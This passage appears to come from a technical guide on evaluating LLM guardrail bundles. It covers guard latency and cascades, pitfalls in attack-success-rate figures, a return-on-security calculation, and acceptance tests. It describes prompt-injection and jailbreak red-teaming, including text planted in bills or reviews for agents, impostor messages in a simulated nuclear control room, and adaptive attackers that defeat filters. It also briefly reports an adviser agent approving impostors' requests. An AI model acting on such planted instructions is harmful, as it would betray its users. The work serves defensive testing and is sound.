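| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 4.30 s | 4.82 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 7.88 s | 8.59 s |

Mistral Large with step-by-step reasoning was the slowest, averaging 8.9 seconds. All the authors work at Enkrypt AI, which makes the two fastest guards in the test. They don't name the hardware in their description of the method, and the hosted services' times may include network delays that another developer wouldn't have. The large gap between small classifiers and reasoning models is probably real, but small differences between products need an independent test.

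Kumar and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning detects attacks best, but their results clearly support this only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved on all five sets of attacks. With GPT-4o, reasoning took more than three times as long as detailed instructions and had lower F1 scores on four of the five sets.

A developer should time guards on legitimate requests as well as on attacks. Think-guard took seven times as long on legitimate requests as on attacks, so a test that timed only attacks would badly underestimate how long users wait.

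NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports delays for whole bundles, tested on 215 interactions with a company chatbot that used Llama 3.1 70B and looked up answers in documents.

| Defences | Mean response time | 95th percentile | Policy violations detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt only | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75.0% |
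| Content checks on input and output | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83.0% |
| The same, with jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89.1% |
| The same, with jailbreak detection and topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.9% |

The full bundle added 0.53 seconds to mean latency and 0.69 seconds to 95th-percentile latency. NVIDIA concludes that the first layer of defence adds the most latency and that later ones add little. However, the first layer contains an input check and an output check, and the output check can't finish until the reply is complete. The later additions are both input checks, which may have overlapped with the first input check.

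Blocked requests may also have lowered these averages, as they did for Luo and Han's efficiency bundle. NVIDIA doesn't say what share of its interactions broke the policies, so users with permitted questions may wait longer than the table suggests. The post doesn't name the graphics processors or report false alarms.

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that runs filters needing little compute first and more demanding ones later. Its main filter is a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here works from word frequencies. The bundle with the SVM, a database of known attacks and a pair of small classifiers took 47 seconds on average to classify an attack. A different bundle that included ShieldGemma, a guard model with two billion parameters, took 450 seconds.

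The paper presents this as a more than tenfold speed-up over ShieldGemma, but the ratio is 9.5, and the 450 seconds is the time for a bundle of four defences. The times are also hard to explain. Even 47 seconds is extremely long for small classifiers reading one prompt, and Rao and colleagues don't report what hardware they used. The same bundle took only 30 seconds without the SVM, a fast filter at the front that blocks nearly all attacks. Adding the SVM should have reduced the average time if the pipeline stops at the first block.

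Rao and colleagues measured latency only on attacks, but a legitimate prompt has to pass every stage of their pipeline. The later stages may not be worth the added latency, because the SVM alone blocked 96.5% of the test attacks, the same share as all three defences together. The SVM also blocked about 13% of legitimate prompts. Rao and colleagues write that it rarely does so, apparently because they misread their specificity figure, which measures the share of attacks blocked.

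### What Anthropic's cascade saved

*Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate was made without measuring running time, by applying Anthropic's list prices to the tokens that the classifiers would read in 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges. The average exchange had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, so nearly all of the classifiers' work was reading the input. The overhead could be very different for an application with short prompts and long replies.

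*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. The first has separate input and output classifiers, like the 2025 system. The second uses one larger classifier that reads each reply together with the prompt. The other two are cascades. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production traffic |
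| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, with about the same rate of vulnerabilities. Switching to an updated classifier by itself reduced compute by a factor of three, so the cascade and the remaining changes account for a factor of about 1.8.

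The first stage was about a third of the size of the second and processed every exchange, while the second processed about 10% of them. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it processes, the first uses 0.33 and the second averages 0.1 across all exchanges, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save at most 23% of the compute, and saving more would require a first stage that uses less.

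They replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the target model's internal activations. The model has to calculate these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The paper estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model.

The 3.5% in the table is a share of the first design's overhead. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the target model's compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table suggests a smaller improvement, since the first design refused 0.073% and the cascade without the probe refused less than the final system.

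Developers who rent a model can't add a probe to read its internal states. Those who run their own models can use Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), which reads these states and checks each token as the model writes it. On Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, it increased end-to-end time by 0.82% to 2.26%. Much of the engineering went into scheduling, because waiting for a risk score at the wrong moment can stall every request the server is processing, a delay far longer than the guard's own calculation.

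### Attacks that the first check misses

In a cascade, the stronger second check runs only on inputs that the first check flags, so it cannot catch attacks that the first one misses. Suppose the 20 ms check flags 90% of attacks and the 600 ms check catches 95% of those. The cascade then stops 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of attacks, and even a perfect second check would raise this only to 90%. If the cascade blocks only after the second check, an attacker needs to get past just one of the two checks, rather than both as under the any-rule.

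The usual remedy is to make the first check over-sensitive. A false alarm then delays the reply instead of causing a refusal, so the developer can accept many more false alarms. In the first of its cascades, Anthropic set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks. This works best when the first check is already accurate. Anthropic's probe alone missed only about 1.4% of attacks in a collection of roughly 7,000 exchanges when it was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. But the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to beat the probe, so the figure may be too optimistic.

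A developer can look for attacks that a faster check missed by running a slower check on a random sample of the requests it passed. Doing this after the user has received the reply adds no delay. Sampling 1% of traffic adds an average of about 6 ms of computing time per request.

### Choosing defences for each request

An application can estimate the risk of each request and choose a defence bundle to match. *Adaptive Hardening of Large Language Model Security* (Namer and Maltzman, 2024), a published technical disclosure, describes one such design. A classifier trained on various prompt attacks reads the prompts and the response, takes the current threat situation into account, and selects a "control profile", which sets the security controls. The abstract lists lower costs and faster responses as benefits but gives no measurements, so it is not evidence that the design works.

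In the recruiter's tool, a typed message from a logged-in recruiter might get only the 20 ms check. A request with a CV attached might get both checks, and the model would handle it without access to the email tool. If one request in ten has an attachment, the average delay is 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 80 ms. This rule doesn't need a classifier, because the application can detect an attachment directly, and a candidate can't change the result by rewording the CV.

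A classifier can respond to subtler signs of risk, but it takes time to run. Like the first check in a cascade, it can also miss an attack that looks harmless, which then gets the lightest bundle. The developer therefore has to test the selection rule together with all the bundles it can choose, because a low attack success rate against the strictest bundle is weak evidence of how well the system stops attacks that get a lighter one.

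### Time limits

A developer can cap the delay by giving each guard a time limit, but attackers can try to slow guard models past that limit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target* that the application then either passes unchecked requests (fail-open), which lets attacks through, or blocks them (fail-closed), which denies service to legitimate users.

The developer needs to choose and state one of these rules even if nobody attacks the guards. With the four parallel guards above and a limit of 200 ms, about 4% of requests would reach the limit. A fail-closed rule would refuse all of these, and the refusals could outnumber the guards' own false alarms. Under a fail-open rule, the same requests would skip at least one check, though the other guards would usually still run.

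The response to a guard timeout can depend on the action. A chatbot might still show an ordinary reply, while an agent might refuse to send email or pay an invoice until the check finishes. Developers should test for attacks and false alarms with the time limits switched on, because timeouts can change the results of both tests.

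## Reading an expected risk-reduction figure

A developer comparing bundles will often see a claim such as "this bundle reduces risk by 90%". It usually means the attack success rate fell by 90% in some test, for example from 40% to 4%. To use the claim, the developer needs to know the starting rate, which attacks the test included, how many attempts the attacker got, who judged success, and whether anyone tested the complete bundle. These details can change the figure more than adding another guard would.

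### The baseline and the attacks

A 90% reduction from 40% leaves 4 successes in 100 attacks, while the same reduction from 2% leaves 1 in 500.

When a test includes several attacks, the result also depends on whether the tester divides the success rates for each attack before averaging. Luo and Han divide first, which is why their utility and efficiency bundles have similar figures on GPT-5.4-mini (92.3% and 90.4%). Averaging first gives 98.9% and 84.3%. Dividing first gives an attack that rarely works the same weight as one that usually works. Averaging first suits a developer who expects attackers to use all five attacks equally often.

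Some test sets also include harmless requests among the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 "harmful" prompts from a published jailbreak study, in which 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. If a bundle refuses the question about dating apps, the refusal counts as risk reduction even though it is a false alarm.

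The figure may also come from multiplying the miss rates of separate guards. For Luo and Han's three output guards, this would have understated the remaining risk by a factor of about four.

### One attempt or many

Suppose an attacker makes $N$ attempts at each goal in a set $D$, and $I_{d,n}$ is 1 if attempt $n$ at goal $d$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for both of these quantities:

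$$\text{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I_{d,n}\qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n} I_{d,n}$$

The average success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The any-success rate is the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once. If every attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the average is 1%, but over 100 attempts the any-success rate is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

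A risk reduction can shrink as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a bundle cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 5% to 0.5%, a 90% reduction. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 99.4% to 39.4%, a 60% reduction. Over 500 attempts, it falls from nearly 100% to 92%, an 8% reduction.

Luo and Han's full results show the same effect. For each defence, they report success in a single run, which tries every version of an attack once, and success within the full budget. Their disguise attack has three versions and a budget of 36 attempts, so the full budget covers 12 runs. These are the results on Vicuna:

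| Output guard | Success in one run | Reduction | Success in full budget | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.7% | – | 100% | – |
| Llama Guard | 35.3% | 32% | 97% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 15.5% | 70% | 65% | 35% |

The choice of measure can also hide a difference between bundles. Two bundles, PromptGuard with WildGuard on inputs and Llama Guard with WildGuard on outputs, each reduce single-run success by about 91%, averaged over all five attacks and both target models. With the full budgets, the first reduces success by 86.7% and the second by 83.7%.

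A developer can't convert between the average success rate per attempt and the share of goals achieved at least once without knowing how success varies between goals. An average of 1% could mean that every goal has a 1% chance, or that one goal in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 attempts at each goal, the expected share achieved is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. With WildGuard in place, the attack achieved 65% of goals in 12 runs, but it would have achieved 87% if each goal had the same 15.5% chance per run.

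Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the temperature of two Llama 2 models. At most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

They also criticise a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, because the new attack had 392 attempts at each prompt and the older one had a single attempt. In their own test, repeating each of 160 plain prompts 50 times achieved a success rate of 83% on a Llama 2 model, higher than many elaborate jailbreaks had achieved on it with a similar number of attempts.

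Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing success rates is meaningful when two conditions hold. The underlying quantities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing the success rate for one attempt with the rate for 392 attempts fails the first condition, even if both tests are accurate.

### What 100 attacks can show

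If a bundle stops all 100 attacks in a test, its true attack success rate may still be above zero. A bundle with a true rate of $p$ stops 100 independent attacks with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. When none of $n$ attacks succeeds, the upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

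A relative reduction is also uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed without a bundle and 6 succeed with it, an 85% reduction. If those 6 are among the original 40, the bundle stopped 34 of the 40, and a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 70% to 94%. The test result is therefore consistent with a claimed reduction of either 75% or 90%.

More attempts at the same goals add little evidence. Luo and Han allow up to 80 attempts at each of 100 goals, but if a guard consistently misses one kind of request, it may miss the same few goals on every attempt. For the any-success rate, the sample size is still 100. Similarly, 500 prompts built from five templates may provide little more evidence than five prompts. The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to attacks adapted to the bundle.

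### Errors by the judge

Judges make two kinds of error. They miss some real successes and count some failed attacks as successes. If the judge recognises a share $h$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures, an attack with a true success rate of $\alpha$ has an expected measured rate of

$$h\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose $h$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%. Without a bundle, the true rate is 40% and the measured rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 39%. With a bundle, the true rate is 2% and the measured rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%. The bundle reduces the true rate by 95%, but the measured rate falls by only 83%. Even a perfect bundle would have a measured rate of 5%, a reduction of 87%. A much larger $f$ would explain the jailbreak rates of about 90% in Abdulkadir's study.

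The error may disappear if the bundle replaces blocked replies with a stock refusal that the judge always recognises. Then $f$ is close to zero with the bundle, the measured rate is about 1.8%, and the measured reduction is 95%. Adding the bundle can therefore change the judge's errors. Luo and Han's judge, for example, was more accurate on outputs from defended models.

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can misstate the difference between their success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 46% for the first system if the judge recognises 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. It is 60% for the second if those figures are 90% and 30%.

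In one cited study, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models by how often a jailbreak succeeded. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while using ChatGPT as the judge gave 64% and 36%.

A judge's false positives matter more when one success in many attempts is enough to count an attack as successful. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, then over 80 attempts it will report a success for 55% of the goals that the attacker never achieved.

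The developer can estimate these errors by reading a sample of the outputs. If the judge reports six successes in 100 attacks, a person can check all six and a random sample of the other 94, then do the same for the test without the bundle. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and jailbreaking method.

### Why the best of many looks too good

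A developer who tests many bundles and picks the one with the lowest measured ASR will probably pick one whose measured ASR is below its true ASR by chance. Suppose 48 bundles all have a true ASR of 45%, and each is tested on its own random set of 50 attacks. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The lowest of the 48 will be about 29% on average, which is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. If the undefended model also has an ASR of 45%, the developer would report a risk reduction of about 35% from defences that do nothing.

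*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each option's estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of the original figures confirms that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move apart, because luck is then less likely to decide which option is chosen.

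Testing every configuration on the same attacks also weakens the effect. An unusually easy set of attacks raises all the measured rates, so it doesn't favour any one configuration. If half the variance in the results came from the choice of attacks and affected every configuration equally, the best of the 48 would appear near 34%. Some bias remains, as de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) point out for models that share a validation set in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*.

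*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when errors are normally distributed and the developer uses a fresh test to choose:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value in $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three draws and 2.2 for 48). Suppose the true ASRs of the 48 configurations have a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 7 points. Then $\sigma$ is about 8 points and $h^2$ is about 0.25. On average, the configuration with the lowest measured ASR would score about 27%, but its true ASR would be about 41%.

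The developer can correct for this by moving each result towards the average of all the configurations, which is a simple version of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose. The best result is 18 points below the average, and only a quarter of that gap is likely to be real.

Luck can also mislead a developer who tests only one new defence and keeps it if the measured ASR falls. Suppose the defence raises the true ASR by 5 points, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. The defence will appear to lower the ASR about one time in six, and in those cases the measured reduction averages 2.6 points.

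Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this bias in prompts tuned for maths and law questions. They used two search methods and eleven open-weight models. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and search method.

These gaps probably exaggerate the bias. The reference is an average over the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights, so part of the gap is the winner's real advantage. Zhang and colleagues also chose the winner on one half of the data and scored it on the other half. The original winner's score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the average of those scores over ten splits. That difference is small next to the 16 points in the invented example, perhaps partly because the prompts shared the same questions, but it could easily determine which of two bundles is chosen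 when their measured rates differ by less than a point.

### Retesting the winner

Retesting on a fresh set of attacks removes the bias, because the winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over. If the developer retests the configuration that appeared to have an ASR of 29%, the new result will be 45% on average. With 50 fresh attacks, the retest still has a standard error of 7 points, so the developer should use a larger set. With 400 attacks, the standard error is 2.5 points.

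The bias returns if the developer uses the fresh set to choose again. Suppose the developer retests five configurations, all with a true ASR of 45%, on separate sets of 50 attacks. The lowest of the five measured ASRs would average about 37%. To avoid this, the developer can either choose one configuration before the retest or keep a third set of attacks for the final figure.

Fresh data can't correct a wrong model's prediction. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fits past data well, but the option it rates best achieves nothing. Estimating the model on separate data doesn't help, because the model is wrong about that option. A recommender that multiplies the miss rates of separate guards could have the same problem. If it picks the bundle with the lowest predicted miss rate, it will tend to pick guards whose misses overlap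 more than predicted. Measuring each guard's miss rate again on fresh attacks would repeat this mistake, so the developer has to test the whole bundle together.

### From a success rate to money

An attack success rate doesn't tell the developer how much harm to expect. A common calculation is

$$\text{expected loss per year}=\text{attacks per year}\times\text{success probability}\times\text{average loss per success}.$$

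With 200 attacks a year and a loss of $1,000 per success, cutting the attack success rate from 40% to 6% lowers the expected annual loss by 85%, from $80,000 to $12,000. With 20 attacks a year, the reduction is still 85%, but it saves only $6,800.

The first two terms need to use the same unit. If the developer counts individual attempts, the success probability should be the average over attempts. If the developer counts attackers who each make 100 attempts at one goal, the success probability should be the any-success rate. In the earlier example, multiplying the number of attackers by the 1% chance per attempt would understate the loss by a factor of 63.

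Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, applied a version of this calculation to an application that answers questions from retrieved documents. They used a small DeepSeek model and 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked the application with Garak, a tool that automatically probes language models for weaknesses, and with their own test for leaks of personal data.

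The undefended application was compared with three controls. Access control made the personal data unavailable for retrieval, redaction replaced sensitive details in retrieved documents before the documents reached the model, and NeMo Guardrails checked the model's replies.

They used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the success probability as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ from $s$ successes in $n$ attempts. With no successes in 50 attempts, the estimate is 1.9% rather than zero. They then simulated each attack 10,000 times. When an attack succeeded, the program drew a loss from a triangular distribution whose minimum, most likely value and maximum were based on an IBM report about data breaches. For leaks of personal data, these values were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000.

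The table shows the estimated success probabilities and the average loss from each distribution.

| Attack | Average loss per success | No control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak of personal data | $185,000 | 98% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | $73,667 | 99% | 12% | 99% | 99% |
| Instructions typed by the user | $53,667 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
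| Prompts written by an attacking model | $35,167 | 7% | 11% | 4% | 7% |
| Getting the model to repeat text | $3,700 | 76% | 81% | 76% | 79% |
| **Total expected loss** | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| **Return on control** | | – | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

Access control reduces the expected loss by 94%. The return on control is the fall in expected loss divided by the control's cost. Moulton and colleagues set that cost at $30,000 for each of the three controls.

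The averages can be calculated without simulation. For leaks of personal data, 98% of $185,000 is about $181,300, close to the simulated figure of $181,223. Simulation is useful for questions about unusually bad outcomes, such as the chance of losing more than $300,000.

The return of 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails comes entirely from simulation noise. NeMo Guardrails didn't lower the measured success rate of any attack and slightly raised one, so the calculation without simulation gives a return just below zero.

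The 94% figure also depends on how Moulton and colleagues modelled access control. They blocked retrieval of the personal data for every request, so attempts to leak it were almost certain to fail. A real policy would let authorised users retrieve the data, and an attacker might take over one of their accounts. Access control also reduced successful typed injections from 500 of 500 to none. Moulton and colleagues don't clearly explain this result, and hiding documents shouldn't by itself stop a model from obeying typed instructions. If all 500 had still succeeded, the reduction in expected loss would have been 77% and the return about 8.

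### Changing one assumption

The study includes no attack frequency. It adds up the losses from one attack of each type and compares the total with an annual cost, so the returns implicitly assume that each type of attack happens once a year. Other frequencies give these returns:

| Attacks of each type | Access control | Redaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten a year | 98 | 60 |
| One a year | 9.8 | 6.0 |
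| One every ten years | 0.98 | 0.60 |

In the last row, both controls cost more than they save. The success rates, the losses and the 94% reduction are the same in every row.

Moulton and colleagues also assumed equal costs, so that the returns would reflect only differences in expected loss. If access control cost $60,000 and redaction still cost $30,000, then with one attack of each type a year, the returns would be 4.9 and 6.0, and redaction would rank first. But after subtracting its cost, access control would save about $235,000 and redaction about $149,000. A developer who can afford either control and needs only one should compare these net savings, because a smaller purchase can have a higher return and still save less than a larger one.

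### Using unreliable figures to rank options

Changing the frequency of every attack by the same factor multiplies every return by that factor, so access control still ranks above redaction. A developer who doesn't know whether attacks happen monthly or once a decade can still use the figures to choose between the two. An error in the loss estimates also leaves the order unchanged if it scales all the losses equally.

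A judge's errors can cancel out in the same way. If $h$ and $f$ are the same for every bundle, and $h$ is larger than $f$, a bundle with a higher true ASR also has a higher expected measured ASR. Using the same attacks for every bundle also helps, because a difficult set affects all of them.

The optimiser's curse makes the bundle with the best test result look better than it is, but that bundle is still the best guess if the developer tested every bundle equally thoroughly and has no other reason to prefer one. This may not hold when the tests differ in size. Suppose one bundle has a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 20% on 10 attacks and another has 25% on 500. If the bundles' true rates average 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points, correcting for the curse moves the first result to about 43% and the second to about 28%, so the second bundle is the better choice.

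The ranking of bundles is less reliable when an error affects some bundles more than others. For example, a judge may misread the partial refusals that a safety prompt produces but correctly read a guard's stock refusals. To test the ranking, the developer can vary each doubtful input over a plausible range. If two bundles swap places within that range, the developer can reasonably choose between them on false alarms or latency instead.

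A ranking can't show whether any of the options is good enough. If each type of attack happens once every ten years, access control still has the highest return of the three controls, but it costs slightly more than it saves.

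## Testing the bundle on other models and against adaptive attackers

The top-ranked bundle may still not be good enough to use, so the developer needs to put it through an acceptance test with limits set in advance. The test described here has six steps, and if a bundle fails an early one, the developer can skip the rest.

### Freezing the bundle and removing its parts

First, the developer freezes the bundle by recording the exact versions of the target model and guard models, the system prompt, the thresholds, the order of the defences, the time limits and the tools. Changing even one threshold creates a different bundle that has not been tested.

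Second, the developer tests the bundle on attacks and legitimate requests that weren't used to select it. Each attack needs several runs. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested an NVIDIA research assistant in 22 scenarios, running 21 attacks five times each in every scenario. At least one run succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some where the average risk was very low. They also warn that a fixed set of attacks can only put an upper limit on how secure a system is, not prove it secure.

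Third, the developer removes one defence at a time and repeats the test. For four defences this takes four extra runs, while testing every combination would take 16. If the attack success rate barely rises without a defence, and that defence adds false alarms or delay, the developer can drop it. Two defences that catch the same attacks will both look unnecessary, because when either is removed the other still catches them, so the developer should drop one and test again before dropping the second. The developer then needs to test the smaller bundle on new attacks, having used the old ones to choose it.

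### The same guardrails on two models

If the first three steps used a cheaper stand-in for the target model, the fourth step is to repeat the tests on the target itself. Luo and Han's recommended bundles still stopped most attacks on two newer models, but another study had less consistent results.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant. Five agents with different roles run the plant, all using the same language model. An attacker poses as, for example, a regulator, manager or supplier and sends up to ten messages, learning a little about the effect of each. The attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as core cooling. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the text.

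The researchers tested the system with no optional guardrails and with a stack of ten, which included checks on the sender, a two-person rule and a ban on switching off certain alarms. They ran both setups with and without a safety adviser, one of the five agents, and started from either normal operation or a small coolant leak. Each figure below comes from about 72 attack sessions (36 groups of attacks, with two trials each).

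| Start | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4-mini, without → with guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Yes | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal | No | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Leak | Yes | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Leak | No | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

In the first row, the same guardrails lowered the ASR by 16.7 points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaged over all four rows, they lowered it by 6.9 points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points on Claude Haiku 4.5.

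The evidence that the guardrails harmed Claude is weak. The increase in the first row, from 24 successful sessions to 31, could easily be chance. The fall on GPT-5.4-mini, from 13 to 1, is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it is the largest of the four changes on that model. The two average effects differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 5. In the table, each model has one row where the ASR fell and another where it rose, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration.

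They suggest that the guardrails work only when the agents write recognisable action requests or cite procedures, and that Claude's agents more often wrote harmful replies as ordinary prose. This could explain why the guardrails didn't help Claude, but not why they would make things worse.

The safety adviser may better explain the first row. With guardrails on and a normal start, adding the adviser lowered the ASR from 20.8% to 1.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% on Claude. In the logs, the adviser on Claude approved many impostors' requests that the adviser on GPT-5.4-mini rejected. Any defence that runs on the target model changes when the developer switches models, even if its instructions stay the same.

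The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so some of the differences may come from the attacks. When the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against both models, the ASR was 11.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and 8.7% on Claude, so Claude no longer looked weaker. But recorded attacks can't respond to what the model does, and the replay left out the setting with the 1.4% result.

The replay also included two other models. Of the 149 attacks, 50 beat at least one of the four models and none beat all four. This overlap is close to what chance would produce, although Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, about 55 attacks would have beaten at least one model and almost certainly none would have beaten all four. Each model also ran only once, and a second run might have failed on different attacks.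 Still, only 4 of the 17 attacks that beat GPT-5.4-mini beat any other model, so a developer who changes models shouldn't test the new one only on attacks that beat the old one.

### Attackers who adapt

In the fifth step, attackers see how the frozen bundle responds and revise their attacks. This is a harder test than Maiorano's paraphrases, which a language model wrote without feedback from the filter.

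*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed attack with an adaptive one on agents that use banking, Slack and travel tools. Both attacks plant text in something the agent reads, such as a bill or a hotel review. The fixed attack uses one hand-written template. The adaptive attacker is a program that revises its text over six rounds, based only on how often each version succeeded. It is not told which defence it faces. The test had 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

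The researchers tested ten defences on five main models. The table shows eight of them on GPT-4o-mini. The first four try to remove malicious text before the agent reads it, and the last four restrict what the agent can do.

| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
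| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The other two defences, which add warnings or markers to the text, left the adaptive ASR at 40.4% and 46.8%.

In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, partly because the program had to return a new text even if an existing one worked better. A real attacker could use either attack, so the developer should use the higher of the two figures.

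The adaptive results can change which defence a recommender selects. If it picks the lowest ASR among defences that let the agent complete at least 40% of its tasks, it selects PIGuard based on the fixed attack alone. If it instead uses the higher of each defence's fixed-attack and adaptive-attack ASRs, DRIFT and ROPE tie for the lowest at 6.4%. The agent also completes 16 percentage points more of its tasks with ROPE than with PIGuard.

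The ASR against PIGuard had already reached 26.0% after two rounds of revision, and rose only to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. A short adaptive test is therefore much better than none, though on the travel tasks most of the successful attacks came after the sixth round.

An adaptive attacker isn't necessarily strong. With the same number of attempts, the best of four earlier automated attackers achieved an ASR of 5.7% against DataFilter, compared with 12.6% for the fixed attack. The ASR of Ma and colleagues' program fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when they told it why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores. A developer should use several attackers and count a goal as achieved if any of them achieves it. Ma and colleagues also cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who had full knowledge of the defences and ample resources, including human experts, and achieved success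 rates above 90% against most of the prompt-based and filter-based defences they tested.

The value of a defence also varied with the target model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time with no defence. PIGuard lowered this to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 47.4%.

How users phrase their requests also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list, and in 17% of cases where the request specified everything. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but undefended agents showed a similar pattern. A developer whose users often write "do what this email asks" should include such requests in the test.

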